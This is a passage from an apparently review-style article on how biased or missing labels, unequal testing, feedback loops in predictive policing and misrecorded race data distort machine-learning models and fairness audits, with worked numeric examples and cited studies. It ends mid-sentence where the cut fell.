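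Doctors' judgements can have the opposite effect and make a group's illness look milder. Radiologists grade arthritis damage in a knee from an X-ray, and these grades are natural labels for a model that reads such images. Yet Black patients report more pain than White patients whose knees have the same grade. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021), in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, trained a model on knee X-rays with the patients' own pain ratings as the label. Radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the model's predictions accounted for 43%. The X-rays must therefore have contained signs of painful damage that the grades left out, and a model trained on the grades would have learned to ignore those signs.

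Pain ratings are subjective too, and more than half of the gap remained unexplained. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* cites the study, among others, as evidence that a label closer to the true outcome can both improve accuracy and reduce racial inequality. The more recent evidence from Ceccon and colleagues is based on artificial errors in chest X-ray labels, so it shows how underdiagnosis would affect a model but not how common underdiagnosis is.

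### Why ordinary testing misses the problem

The records that developers hold back for testing usually come from the same hospital as the training records, so their labels contain the same mistakes.

Suppose 100 of a group's 1,000 patients have an infection, but doctors miss the 20 who have no fever, so those 20 are recorded as uninfected. A model that reproduces the doctors' diagnoses flags the other 80. It matches the recorded labels for all 1,000 patients, though it misses a fifth of the infections. A second model flags all 100 infected patients and no one else. Tested against the same labels, it appears to have 20 false positives and an accuracy of 98%, so a developer who trusts the labels will choose the first model.

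If doctors miss infections at random, the model cannot imitate them as closely, but the test is still misleading. Patients with a true risk of 0.6 get a score of 0.48, and 48% of them have "infection" in their records, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. Comparing false negative rates would give a warning, because the model flags a smaller share of the group's recorded cases. But the records also understate the group's infection rate, and a lower infection rate can itself raise the false negative rate, as it did on the south side of the city in the first example. The hospital could easily attribute the higher false negative rate to this apparent difference in infections.

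The spending tool would have passed such tests because it predicted costs well for both races. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have accepted cost as a reliable, well-measured label. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing the tool's scores with the patients' health, which the developers had not used as a label.

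Errors are common even in the datasets that researchers use to compare models. *GFLC* (Sulaiman and Roy, 2025) cites an estimate that, on average, 3.4% of the labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio were wrong. This average does not show whether the errors affect one group more than others.

### Fairness constraints that backfire

A developer who finds a gap between groups may add a fairness constraint, which keeps some measure equal across groups during training. A common choice is the true positive rate, the share of actual positive cases that the model flags. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020) show in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* that such a constraint can do harm when one group's labels are less accurate than another's.

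In the first example, two groups are identical except that one has accurate labels and the other has random errors in both directions. Some people recorded as sick in the second group are actually healthy, and any useful rule flags healthy people less often than sick ones, so the rule will seem to miss more cases in that group. If both groups must share one rule, it can equalize these apparent miss rates only by flagging sick and healthy people equally often, which makes it useless for everyone.

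Wang and colleagues found a milder version of this in census data after reversing 30% of the women's labels at random and leaving the men's unchanged. Requiring equal true positive rates narrowed the gap between the sexes from 4.7 percentage points to 1.8. But the false positive rate rose from 47% to 84% for men and from 53% to 78% for women. Accuracy fell from 80% to 73% for men and from 92% to 88% for women.

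The paper also gives a numerical example, set here in a clinic that looks for two signs of a disease. In group A, only the first sign indicates the disease. In group B, either sign does. Group A's labels are correct, but a quarter of group B's are wrong.

| Signs present | Group A | Group B | Group B patients recorded as ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 patients, none ill | 300 patients, none ill | 75 |
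| Second only | 100 patients, none ill | 100 patients, all ill | 75 |
| First only | 100 patients, all ill | 100 patients, all ill | 75 |
| Both | 100 patients, all ill | 100 patients, all ill | 75 |

The single rule that best fits the recorded labels flags everyone with the first sign. It finds all 200 sick patients in group A and 200 of the 300 in group B. On the recorded labels, the true positive rates are 100% and 50%, so a developer might require them to be equal. The best rule that meets this requirement flags everyone with the second sign instead, which makes both recorded rates 50%. In reality, the new rule finds only 100 of the 200 sick patients in group A and still finds 200 of the 300 in group B, so the constraint harms group A without helping group B. With correct labels, the same constraint would have led the developer to flag anyone with either sign, which finds every sick patient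 in both groups but results in 100 unnecessary treatments in group A.

A constraint can also hide a gap. Suppose a model flags 90% of recorded cases and 10% of recorded non-cases in both groups, and doctors overlook a fifth of the infections in one of them. If the model treats the overlooked patients like any other recorded non-cases, it finds 90% of the true infections in the first group, but in the second it finds only

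0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%

The hidden gap of 16 points equals the difference between the model's two flagging rates (80 points) times the difference in the doctors' error rates (0.2). A model that agreed more closely with the records would therefore have a larger hidden gap.

This result depends on the model missing the same kinds of patients as the doctors, as it would if the doctors always missed patients without a fever. If doctors miss infections by chance and never record one in a healthy patient, the recorded cases are a fair sample of the true ones. Equal true positive rates on the recorded labels then mean equal rates for actual infections, and the constraint corrects the model by lowering the threshold for the group whose infections doctors overlook. Wang and colleagues acknowledge earlier research in which fairness constraints reduced the errors that biased labels cause. A hospital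 therefore needs to know what kind of mistakes its doctors make to tell whether a constraint will help, and it can learn this only by checking some recorded outcomes against better evidence.

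## Outcomes that were never observed

Some people have no recorded outcome, like the feverish patient who went home without a blood culture. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) describes the same difficulty in hiring, where an employer sees job performance only for the people it hires. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because an earlier decision determines who gets a label. If people make that decision differently for different groups, one group will have more unobserved outcomes than another.

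### Leaving people out or counting them as healthy

Suppose two groups have 1,000 patients each, and 100 patients in each group have an infection. Doctors test 400 patients in group A and find 80 of the infections. They are more reluctant to test patients in group B, so they test only 200 and find 60. A model developer can count the untested patients as non-cases or leave them out of the training data.

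| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 10% | 10% |
| Patients tested | 400 | 200 |
| Infections found | 80 | 60 |
| Apparent risk if untested patients count as non-cases | 8% | 6% |
| Apparent risk if untested patients are left out | 20% | 30% |

Counting untested patients as non-cases makes both groups look healthier than they are, especially group B. This has the same effect as recording 20% of group A's infections and 40% of group B's as "no infection". A test set built the same way will contain the same errors, so the understated infection rates will look correct. If doctors then use the model's scores to decide whom to test, they will test even fewer patients from group B.

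Leaving out the untested patients has the opposite effect, making both groups look sicker than they are. Group B looks the sicker of the two because doctors tested only its members who seemed most ill. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) expresses the problem in symbols. The hospital wants P(Y=1 | X), the chance of infection given a patient's features, but the model estimates P(Y=1 | X, D=1), the chance among patients with those features whom a doctor decided to test.

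The two are equal if the outcomes are missing at random, meaning that the decision to test depended only on recorded features. But if doctors also tested patients because they looked pale or confused, and nobody wrote that down, the tested patients will be sicker than untested ones with the same record.

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) explain in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* that developers often count untested patients as negative, rather than excluding them, because a model trained only on tested patients may apply only to the small fraction of people who get tested.

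### When unequal testing makes a model less accurate for one group

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens distinguish two kinds of inequality in testing. "Disparate censorship" means groups have different overall testing rates, perhaps only because one group is younger and healthier. "Undertesting" means doctors test one group less often at the same level of risk. Even undertesting leaves the labels correct if every skipped test would have been negative.

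When doctors miss infections, the effect on the model depends on how the groups differ. If the groups have the same features and risks, the missed infections lower everyone's scores equally.

When one group has more high-risk members, the effect of undertesting depends on which group doctors undertest. The researchers prove that undertesting the lower-risk group creates no gap in how well the model ranks patients. Their proof assumes that the features determine the disease exactly, that risk scores follow bell curves of equal width, and that doctors test everyone above a threshold and a few others at random. Undertesting the higher-risk group can create a gap. Members of that group make up a growing share of patients as risk rises, so if they go untested, recorded infections can become rarer where real infections are most common. The model may then rank sicker patients below healthier ones.

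The same disease may also cause different symptoms in different groups, as heart attacks can in women and men. If doctors test women less, few of the recorded cases will show women's symptoms, and the model will mostly learn men's.

### How unequal testing is in American hospitals

Chang and colleagues studied emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and Michigan Medicine in Ann Arbor. They paired each Black patient's visit with a White patient's visit at the same hospital, which left 94,320 visits in Boston and 141,510 in Michigan. They then compared how often each group received seven common types of test. Four types showed significant differences at both hospitals. The differences here are in percentage points, and a positive number means doctors tested White patients more often.

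| Test | Boston | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| Metabolic panel | +1.5 | +1.9 |
| Blood culture | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| Troponin | −2.1 | −2.2 |

Before matching, the gap in blood count testing in Boston was 9.1 points, so most of it came from differences in age, sex, complaint and urgency. Nurses may rate the same illness as less urgent in a Black patient, and matching on urgency would then hide some undertesting. However, the results were similar when the researchers left the urgency rating out of the matching.

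Chang and colleagues conclude that a model trained on such data may underestimate Black patients' risk of serious infection. They did not measure this effect, because nobody knows which untested patients were infected. They also could not tell whether Black patients were tested too little or White patients were tested too much.

A rough calculation suggests the direct effect would be small. Boston doctors ordered about 8% fewer cultures for Black patients than for matched White patients. If the missing cultures would have been positive as often as the others, a true risk of 10% among Black patients would appear in the data as 9.2%. The real distortion is probably smaller, since doctors tend to skip the patients who seem least ill. But the researchers note that many diagnoses depend on these tests, so small differences could have widespread effects.

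A larger study, *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions* (Ellenbogen, Weygandt and colleagues, 2024), found a wider gap. It analysed 3.68 million hospital encounters in Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey and North Carolina from 2016 to 2018 in which the final diagnosis was nausea or vomiting, abdominal pain, chest pain or fainting. The tests were mainly scans, endoscopies and heart stress tests. Among patients sent home from the emergency department, Black patients had 0.74 times the odds of being tested that White patients had, after adjustment for hospital, insurance and local income. If a third of White patients were tested, about 27% of comparable Black patients would be. The study found no gap among patients admitted to hospital, and none between Hispanic and White patients sent home.

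This gap does not show how many illnesses doctors missed. Hospitals record a diagnosis such as "chest pain" only when they have found no more specific cause, so the tests in this study had mostly found nothing. Ellenbogen and colleagues suggest that White patients may have had more unnecessary tests, and that Black patients may be at greater risk of a missed diagnosis. If unnecessary testing of White patients explains the whole gap, counting untested Black patients as healthy would be mostly correct.

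Some models predict a doctor's decision directly. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (Licoppe, An and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained on emergency visits to the same Boston hospital. Adding race as a feature lowered the predicted chance of admission by an average of 3.1 percentage points for Black patients and 5.0 for Hispanic patients, and raised it by 1.9 for White patients. The AUC hardly changed, from 0.838 to 0.839. The data cannot show whether the patients with lower predictions needed a bed less often or were less likely to get one when they needed it.

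### Drug arrests in Oakland

Police records depend heavily on where officers look. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, studied what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used their drug crime records to decide where to patrol. They used an algorithm published by the developers of PredPol, then one of the most widely used programs of this kind. It divides a city into boxes about 150 metres across and predicts a crime rate for each box n at time t:

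rate = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the box's long-term crime level. Each crime recorded there, at time tᵢ, raises the predicted rate by an amount that fades with time, much as aftershocks become less likely after an earthquake. θ sets the size of the increase, and ω sets how fast it fades. A box with no recorded crime gets a low predicted rate even if no officer ever goes there, just as an untested patient may count as healthy.

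For comparison, the researchers estimated where drug users lived by applying a national health survey to a simulated population of Oakland. Estimated drug use was similar across racial groups and spread across the city, but recorded drug crime was concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard. These mostly poor and non-White areas had 200 times more recorded arrests than other neighbourhoods, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016). The algorithm would have sent patrols back to these areas. Compared with White residents, it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate and people of other races at 1.5 times the rate, according to Isaac's *Human in the Loop* (2018).

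In a second simulation, patrols had an extra 20% chance each day of discovering additional crime in the boxes they were sent to. These discoveries entered the records, and the predicted rates in the targeted boxes rose further above those elsewhere.

PredPol replied that it excluded drug crimes from its predictions because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. Isaac cites emails from 2012 and 2013 in which the company's lobbyist listed drug crime among the crimes PredPol predicted. Other critics objected that people do not always use drugs at home. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* responds that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home, and that the second simulation does not depend on where drug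 users live.

### Why the records may never correct themselves

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses the loop mathematically. In its model, one officer draws a ball from an urn each day to choose which of two areas to patrol. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball for that area goes into the urn.

Suppose crime is equally common in both areas, but the urn starts with 20 balls for A and 10 for B because the police used to patrol A more. Area A will then receive two thirds of the patrols on average, however long the process continues. The officer finds twice as many crimes in A only because the officer goes there twice as often, so the records never show that crime is equally common in both areas.

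If the crime rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, almost all patrols eventually go to B, but this can take a very long time. Apart from chance variation, the number of balls for B grows in proportion to the number for A raised to the power 11/10. If each area starts with ten balls, B would have only about 61% of the balls after some 2,600 recorded crimes. A police department might therefore never come close to the end state described in the proof.

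Crime reports from the public weaken the loop because residents can make them no matter where the officer is. If these reports have the same weight in the data as the officer's discoveries, area A ends up with 46% of patrols, close to its 48% share of crime. If they have a tenth of the weight, it ends up with 38%. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research in which about 80% of crime reports came from victims or witnesses and about 6% from police at the scene. A runaway loop is therefore less likely for burglary than for drug possession, which usually has no victim to call the police.

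Public reports of crime are also incomplete. Isaac cites a study of American surveys from 1973 to 2005 in which the police heard about only 40% of non-lethal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes, and non-White victims were less likely to report. He also cites an estimate that minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá that predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom reported crimes, so residents there who need protection may get less of it.

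### Evidence from working police departments

A team that included PredPol's founders tested the software in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers were randomly given a patrol map drawn by either the algorithm or a human analyst. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests inside the mapped boxes were about twice as high on algorithm days, but more crime occurred in those boxes, and arrests per crime were unchanged or lower.

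The experiment shows that the algorithm did not make arrests more unequal than the analysts' maps did, but both kinds of map could still have been biased. The experiment was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop, because crimes recorded on one day could influence both kinds of map on later days. The software used only reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, and the researchers say that pessimism may be warranted if police use arrests or discretionary offences instead.

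The Markup (2021) analysed 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 American cities and counties. The software predicted crime most often in areas with more Black and Latino residents. But in the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in the areas it flagged were the same on days with a prediction as on days without one. If patrols ignored the predictions, or followed them without making more arrests, the predictions would have added little to arrest records. Almost every department refused to say how officers had responded.

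Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, found clearer effects in an American jurisdiction of more than a million people. In November 2019 the jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to the crimes PredPol used, which changed the boxes officers were told to patrol. The software kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare similar places with and without patrol instructions. The instructions reduced serious property and violent crime by about three incidents per 1,000 boxes, and weaker evidence suggested that they increased recorded traffic incidents. They also widened the gap between Black and White people in arrests for serious violence and traffic incidents.

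The direction of the loop therefore depends on the type of crime. When patrols deter burglary, fewer burglaries enter the records and the next prediction for that box falls. When patrols find traffic offences that would otherwise go unrecorded, a model trained on those offences will lead police to send more patrols.

In a more recent simulation of 300 days of policing in Baltimore, Semsar and colleagues found feedback loops both with predictive software and with the older practice of patrolling known hot spots. The software was fairer on average over that period than hot-spot patrols, but its bias grew faster. In some versions, the loop sent more officers to White neighbourhoods. None of these studies observed a runaway loop in a working police department, so the evidence that unequal records lead to unequal predictions is stronger than the evidence that the inequality keeps growing.

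### Estimating the missing outcomes

Even without more tests, the hospital can set limits on group B's true risk. Doctors found 60 infections among its 1,000 patients and left 800 untested, so between 60 and 860 patients were infected, or 6% to 86%. These bounds assume only that the tests are accurate, but the range is so wide that it is nearly useless. If doctors tend to test the sicker patients, the untested 800 should be infected no more often than the tested 200, of whom 30% were infected. That lowers the upper bound to 30%. The same reasoning gives a range of 8% to 20% for group A. Because the ranges overlap, the hospital cannot tell from its records which group has more infections.

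Differences in how often doctors test can narrow the range. Suppose a second doctor sees similar patients from group B but tests 400 in every 1,000 and finds 80 infections. The extra 200 tests found 20 infections, a rate of 10%. If at most 10% of the 600 patients whom neither doctor would test are infected, the group's true risk is between 8% and 14%.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this idea into a method for training models. The method treats the decision-maker as an instrumental variable, something that affects who gets a label but has no other effect on the outcome. It could also use differences between judges or loan officers. In the hospital, patients must reach the two doctors more or less by chance, and the comparison fails if the second doctor gets the harder cases. The calculation above also assumes that the second doctor tests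 everyone the first would have tested.

Agreement between decision-makers can also help developers infer outcomes that were never observed. If every doctor would leave a certain kind of patient untested, a developer might take this as evidence that such patients are healthy. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) applies this idea to child maltreatment hotlines, where staff decide which calls to investigate. The approach assumes that agreement comes from expertise, so if the experts share a prejudice, the model will learn that too.

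Testing a random sample requires fewer assumptions. If the hospital tested a random 200 of group B's 800 untested patients, it would expect to find about ten infections. It could then estimate that doctors had missed about 40 infections in all, and put the group's true risk between roughly 8% and 12%. If patients who distrust the hospital refuse the test, the sample is no longer random. In Ensign and colleagues' model, an officer who chose areas at random would likewise learn the true crime rates. The method is harder to justify where mistakes have serious consequences. A bank would have to lend to people it expects to default, and a court would have to release defendants it considers dangerous.

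Researchers can sometimes find or estimate a missing outcome from another source. A later admission to a different hospital may reveal an infection, and Blattner and Nelson used refused mortgage applicants' other debts to estimate how they would have repaid. Such sources help only if they capture the outcome about equally well for every group, or if researchers know how much they miss in each group. The Oakland comparison, for example, relies on people of all races being equally willing to report drug use in a survey.

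## Race and ethnicity recorded wrongly or not at all

A hospital can't compare a model's mistakes across groups unless it knows which group each patient belongs to, and often it doesn't. A wrong group label, like the one the clerk typed for the Native American patient, may not change any predictions but can still make the reported accuracy gap too small or too large. If the hospital then tries to help the group's members, for instance by collecting more of their records or lowering the model's threshold for them, it will miss some of them and include some people from other groups.

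### Missing group labels

*Using classification and regression trees (CART) to investigate unknown ethnicity records* (Dean and Ruddle, 2026) examined 24.2 million visits to English emergency services in 2023/24 and found that 14.9% had no known ethnicity. In about half of these, staff had entered "not stated", the code for patients who decline to answer. Most of the rest were coded "not known", which is meant for patients who were not asked or could not reply. The share without a known ethnicity was 12.6% at the NHS trusts that run most hospitals and 39.7% at independent providers. The best predictor of a missing ethnicity was the site that treated the patient, which suggests that some sites collect the information badly.

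Ethnicity was missing for 19.1% of patients with minor conditions and 10.8% of those who needed very urgent care. It was missing for 17.2% of people who came once in the year and 9.4% of those who came more than ten times. A hospital that leaves patients with no recorded ethnicity out of its comparison therefore tests the model on a sicker group than its usual patients.

Race is sometimes missing from records because nobody asked about it. The form that enrols the families of American service members in the military health system, for example, has no question about race. *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System* (McAdam, Richard and colleagues, 2025) found that race or ethnicity was missing for about 63% of these relatives, but for fewer than 5% of serving and retired personnel. Missing data can also be correlated with race. *Handling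 Missing Race and Ethnicity in an EHR-Based Study* (Li, Mosaddegh and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,309 children with bacterial infections at two Atlanta hospitals. Ethnicity was missing for 30% of them. The children with missing ethnicity lived in areas where 57% of residents were Black on average, compared with 35% for the other children.

### Wrong group labels

NHS staff sometimes enter a patient's ethnicity without asking, and the guess may carry over into later records. *Understanding the quality of ethnicity data recorded in health-related administrative data sources* (Razieh, Powell and colleagues, 2025) compared four NHS data sources, three of them covering more than 40 million people each, with the same people's answers in the 2021 census. The table shows how many of the people recorded in each ethnic group chose the same group in the census.

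| Group in the health record | Share with the same answer in the census |
|---|---|
| White British | at least 96% |
| Bangladeshi | at least 93% |
| Indian | at least 83% |
| Chinese | at least 80% |
| Other Black | at most 19% |
| Gypsy or Irish Traveller | at most 6% |

If a hospital used these labels to measure a model's accuracy for Gypsies and Irish Travellers, nearly all the people it counted would have described themselves as something else. The census is an imperfect standard because people sometimes change how they describe themselves and relatives may fill in the form for them, but these problems are unlikely to explain such large differences between groups.

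American records are also least reliable for small groups. Among serving and retired personnel, McAdam and colleagues found that the label was correct for 96% of those recorded as White, 92% of those recorded as Black and 57% of those recorded as American Indian or Alaska Native. *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record* reports that 42 of 561 children surveyed at a Kansas City children's hospital were American Indian or Alaska Native, but the hospital's records showed only six. All 42 also belonged to another group, and the records often listed only one group. Errors are common for children in general. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* reports that the recorded race was wrong for about one child in five at one American health system and up to one in nine at two others, even after lenient matching.

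Such errors can hide a large difference in death rates. *Life Expectancy of American Indian and Alaska Native Persons* (2025) followed people who had stated their own race in a 2008 survey. Of those who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native and died by 2019, only 59% had that race on their death certificate. Most of the other certificates listed them as White, according to Boston University's *Official US Records Underestimate Native American Deaths and Life Expectancy* (2025). The group's death rate was 42% above the national average when calculated from people's own answers, but 5% above it in official statistics.

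Records can also place outsiders in a small group. In *Racial Misclassification of American Indian and Alaska Native People*, Rusk, Chamberlain and colleagues (2025) checked 1,271 people in a Minnesota county whose records described them as American Indian or Alaska Native at least once. The description was wrong for 225 of them. Most of the 225 needed interpreters for languages from the Indian subcontinent or Southeast Asia, so some clerks may have confused two meanings of "Indian". Between 8% and 23% of the misrecorded people smoked, depending on the year, compared with 39% to 47% of actual group members. Including the misrecorded people would have lowered the group's apparent smoking rate by five or six percentage points.

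### How random mix-ups shrink a gap

Suppose the hospital's model misses 20% of infections in minority patients and 10% in majority patients, a gap of 10 points. Of the infected patients recorded as minority, a share p really are, and of those recorded as majority, a share q really are. If clerks mix patients up at random, the hospital will measure these false negative rates:

minority: p × 20% + (1 − p) × 10%

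majority: q × 10% + (1 − q) × 20%

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

measured gap = (p + q − 1) × true gap

Suppose the true rates are 20% in group A and 10% in group B. If 80% of the people recorded as A and 95% of those recorded as B truly belong to those groups, the measured rates are 18% and 10.5%, so the gap looks like 7.5 points instead of 10. If the two shares add up to 100%, both recorded groups contain the same mixture of people and the gap disappears. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) prove a general version of this result in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*.

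The share p can be low even when clerks seldom make mistakes. Suppose 100 infected patients belong to the minority and 900 to the majority, and clerks mislabel 10% of each group. The recorded minority then consists of 90 minority patients and 90 majority patients, so p is only 0.5. Nearly all patients in the recorded majority do belong to the majority, so q is 0.99. With these values, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 4.9 points.

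### When the mix-ups are not random

The formula assumes that misrecorded patients are typical of the group they belong to. Suppose half of the minority patients need an interpreter, and the model misses 30% of their infections because their histories are incomplete. The other half speak fluent English, and the model misses 10% of their infections, the same as for the majority. The true gap is still 10 points. But if the clerk records every fluent speaker as White, only the patients who need an interpreter remain in the recorded minority, and the hospital measures a gap of 20 points. If the clerk instead records the patients who need an interpreter as White, the model misses 10% of infections in the recorded minority and more than 10% in the recorded majority, so the majority appears worse off.

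### Repairs that rely on group labels

Developers who try to equalise a model's accuracy across groups usually need group labels in the training data. In image collections, these labels may be guesses by another model, as *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) points out. In *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) switched up to half of the group labels in census data and in a collection of real and faked face videos, then applied existing methods for reducing unfairness between groups. The more labels they switched, the larger the AUC gaps that remained. A likely reason is that switching many labels leaves the recorded groups with nearly the same mixture of people, so comparing them reveals little to correct.

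Lamy and colleagues suggest that the hospital can compensate by setting a stricter target if the mix-ups are random and it knows p and q. In the example where the measured gap is three quarters of the true gap, a hospital that wants a true gap of at most 4 points should aim for a measured gap of at most 3. This adjustment can make the repair worse if the mix-ups are not random.

### Differences inside a broad category

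A label can be correct but too broad to be useful. *Variability in Survival Outcomes Among Asian Ethnic Groups with Stage IV NSCLC* compared survival among Asian ethnic groups with advanced lung cancer. After adjustment for other differences, Japanese patients had a 47% higher risk of death at any given time than Chinese patients, and Filipino patients had a 21% higher risk. Indian and Pakistani patients did not differ clearly from Chinese patients. A model that gave otherwise similar Asian patients the same predicted risk would underestimate the risk for Japanese patients and overestimate it for Chinese patients. Its predictions could still be right on average for Asian patients, so a comparison between Asian and White patients might not reveal these errors.

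Narrower categories also have drawbacks. Razieh and colleagues found that health records agreed with the census for 93% to 96% of people when ethnicity was divided into five broad groups, but for only 86% to 92% when it was divided into 18. Narrow groups also contain fewer people. *From prediction to practice* describes two models that predicted organ damage from chemotherapy, one trained with narrow subgroups and the other with broad ones. Their overall performance was almost identical. The model trained with narrow subgroups did better for Indian and Pakistani patients and for women, while the other did better for men and older patients, though some of the subgroups were so small that chance could have affected these results.

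### Labels that arrive late

A patient's race may be recorded correctly, but only after the hospital has made its comparison. Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, studied 5.3 million adult patients of American family doctors, using a database that shows when each entry was added. Race was recorded late for 73% of them, and for more than half the delay was at least 60 days.

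The researchers then reconstructed what an analyst would have seen just after the first quarter of 2018, when 41% of the patients had no recorded race. In Arkansas, high blood pressure seemed equally common among Hispanic patients and among Asian and Pacific Islander patients. After the missing labels arrived, the figures for the same quarter showed a gap of more than five percentage points. Errors in the national gaps were smaller, averaging between 0.6 and 2.1 points depending on the condition or test. But at individual practices, 13% of the estimated rates for a racial group were wrong by more than 10 points.

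These were gaps in diagnoses and tests, but a hospital that checks a model's errors every quarter would have the same difficulty. It also could not easily guess the direction of the distortion, because the patients with missing data differ from place to place. The American patients whose race was recorded late were older and less healthy than the others, whereas in English emergency care, ethnicity was missing most often for patients with minor conditions.

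### Too few cases to measure a gap

Perfect labels would still leave the problem of small numbers. Suppose a hospital's test data include 50 minority patients who really had an infection, and the model missed 20% of them. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50) = 0.11

or 11 percentage points either way, so the true false negative rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 31%. If the rate for the majority is 10%, the hospital cannot tell whether there is a gap at all.

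If 5% of patients have an infection, finding 50 cases takes about 1,000 minority patients. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points would take about 250 cases, or 5,000 patients. If a hospital measures a gap of 7.5 points and divides it by 0.75 to correct for wrong race or ethnicity labels, it must also divide the margin of error by 0.75, which makes the margin a third wider.

### Inferring race from names and addresses

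American lenders generally may not ask applicants for car loans about their race, so regulators who want to check for discrimination have to estimate it. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It starts with the racial make-up of everyone in the country with a given surname, then adjusts it for where the person lives:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

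Suppose that half of the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are White, and that 4 in 100,000 Black Americans live in the applicant's area, compared with 1 in 100,000 White Americans. The applicant's probability of being Black is then (0.5 × 4) / (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1), or 80%. A newer version, BIFSG, also uses first names. Both assume that names and addresses are unrelated among people of the same race, which is untrue when relatives who share a surname live near each other.

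Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, used BIFSG to assign the most probable race to each of 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where the electoral roll includes self-reported race. The assigned label was correct for 81% of voters overall, but accuracy varied between groups.

| | Members whom the method labelled correctly | Labels for this group that were correct |
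|---|---|---|
| White | 91% | 86% |
| Hispanic | 79% | 74% |
| Black | 65% | 74% |
| Asian | 57% | 67% |

The researchers then matched each voter to the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same postcode. Premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for White voters when grouped by reported race. Random errors at these rates would have reduced the measured gap to $1.71, but with inferred race it was $3.42. The errors were related to premiums because both the inference method and insurers use addresses. White voters whom the method labels as Black tend to live in areas with many Black residents, where premiums are higher. After adjustment for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger with inferred race ($2.27) than with reported race ($1.74).

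When patients' race was recorded late, inferring it helped only a little. Gosciak and colleagues found that inference with BIFSG had an AUC of 0.94 for identifying Hispanic patients but 0.68 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. They counted each patient towards every group in proportion to the inferred probabilities. This brought the estimated rates for each group closer to the final figures, but it significantly improved the estimated gaps between groups for only three of the six conditions and tests they examined.

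Li and colleagues tried to fill in the missing ethnicity of the Atlanta children from their age, sex, insurance and neighbourhood, without using their names. Their four methods were right for 87% to 91% of the children in the test, but identified only 16% to 33% of the Hispanic children. About a tenth of the children were Hispanic, so labelling every child "non-Hispanic" would have been about 90% accurate.

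The CFPB used inferred race in a series of car loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013, and critics questioned whether such estimates could justify heavy penalties. Insurance regulators in Colorado and New York now envisage similar tests. Another objection is that software should not decide a person's race or sex. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) accepts this objection to labelling individuals, but defends using estimates to measure differences between groups. A company that stores these estimates also creates a list that someone could misuse. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) notes that this risk grows with the amount of data and how long a company keeps it, and most affects the people the measurement is supposed to protect. It adds that without any measurement, important biases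 would go undetected.

Another approach avoids guessing anyone's race. In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) give the example of a bank that knows its applicants' savings and occupations but not their ethnicity. Census tables show the ethnic make-up of each occupation. Many combinations of savings, occupation and ethnicity would fit both sources, so the researchers calculate the gap in loan approvals between ethnic groups for each combination and report the range. In 25,000 simulated cases, the range always included the true gap. The average of the possible gaps was almost exactly right across all cases, but it was often wrong by about 15 percentage points in a single case. The simulations used only three yes-or-no facts about each person, and the number of combinations to check grows exponentially as more facts are added.

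## Whether a larger share of the training data helps a group

The usual remedy for a model that makes more mistakes about a minority is to train it on more records of that minority. This also makes the dataset bigger, so any improvement may come from the group's larger share or just from the extra data. Researchers separate the two by keeping the training set the same size and changing only the fraction that comes from each group, called its subgroup allocation. In some of these experiments, a larger share made the model much more accurate for the group, but in others, removing the group entirely had almost no effect.

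### The best mix in theory

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, begin with an equation for a model's error on one group:

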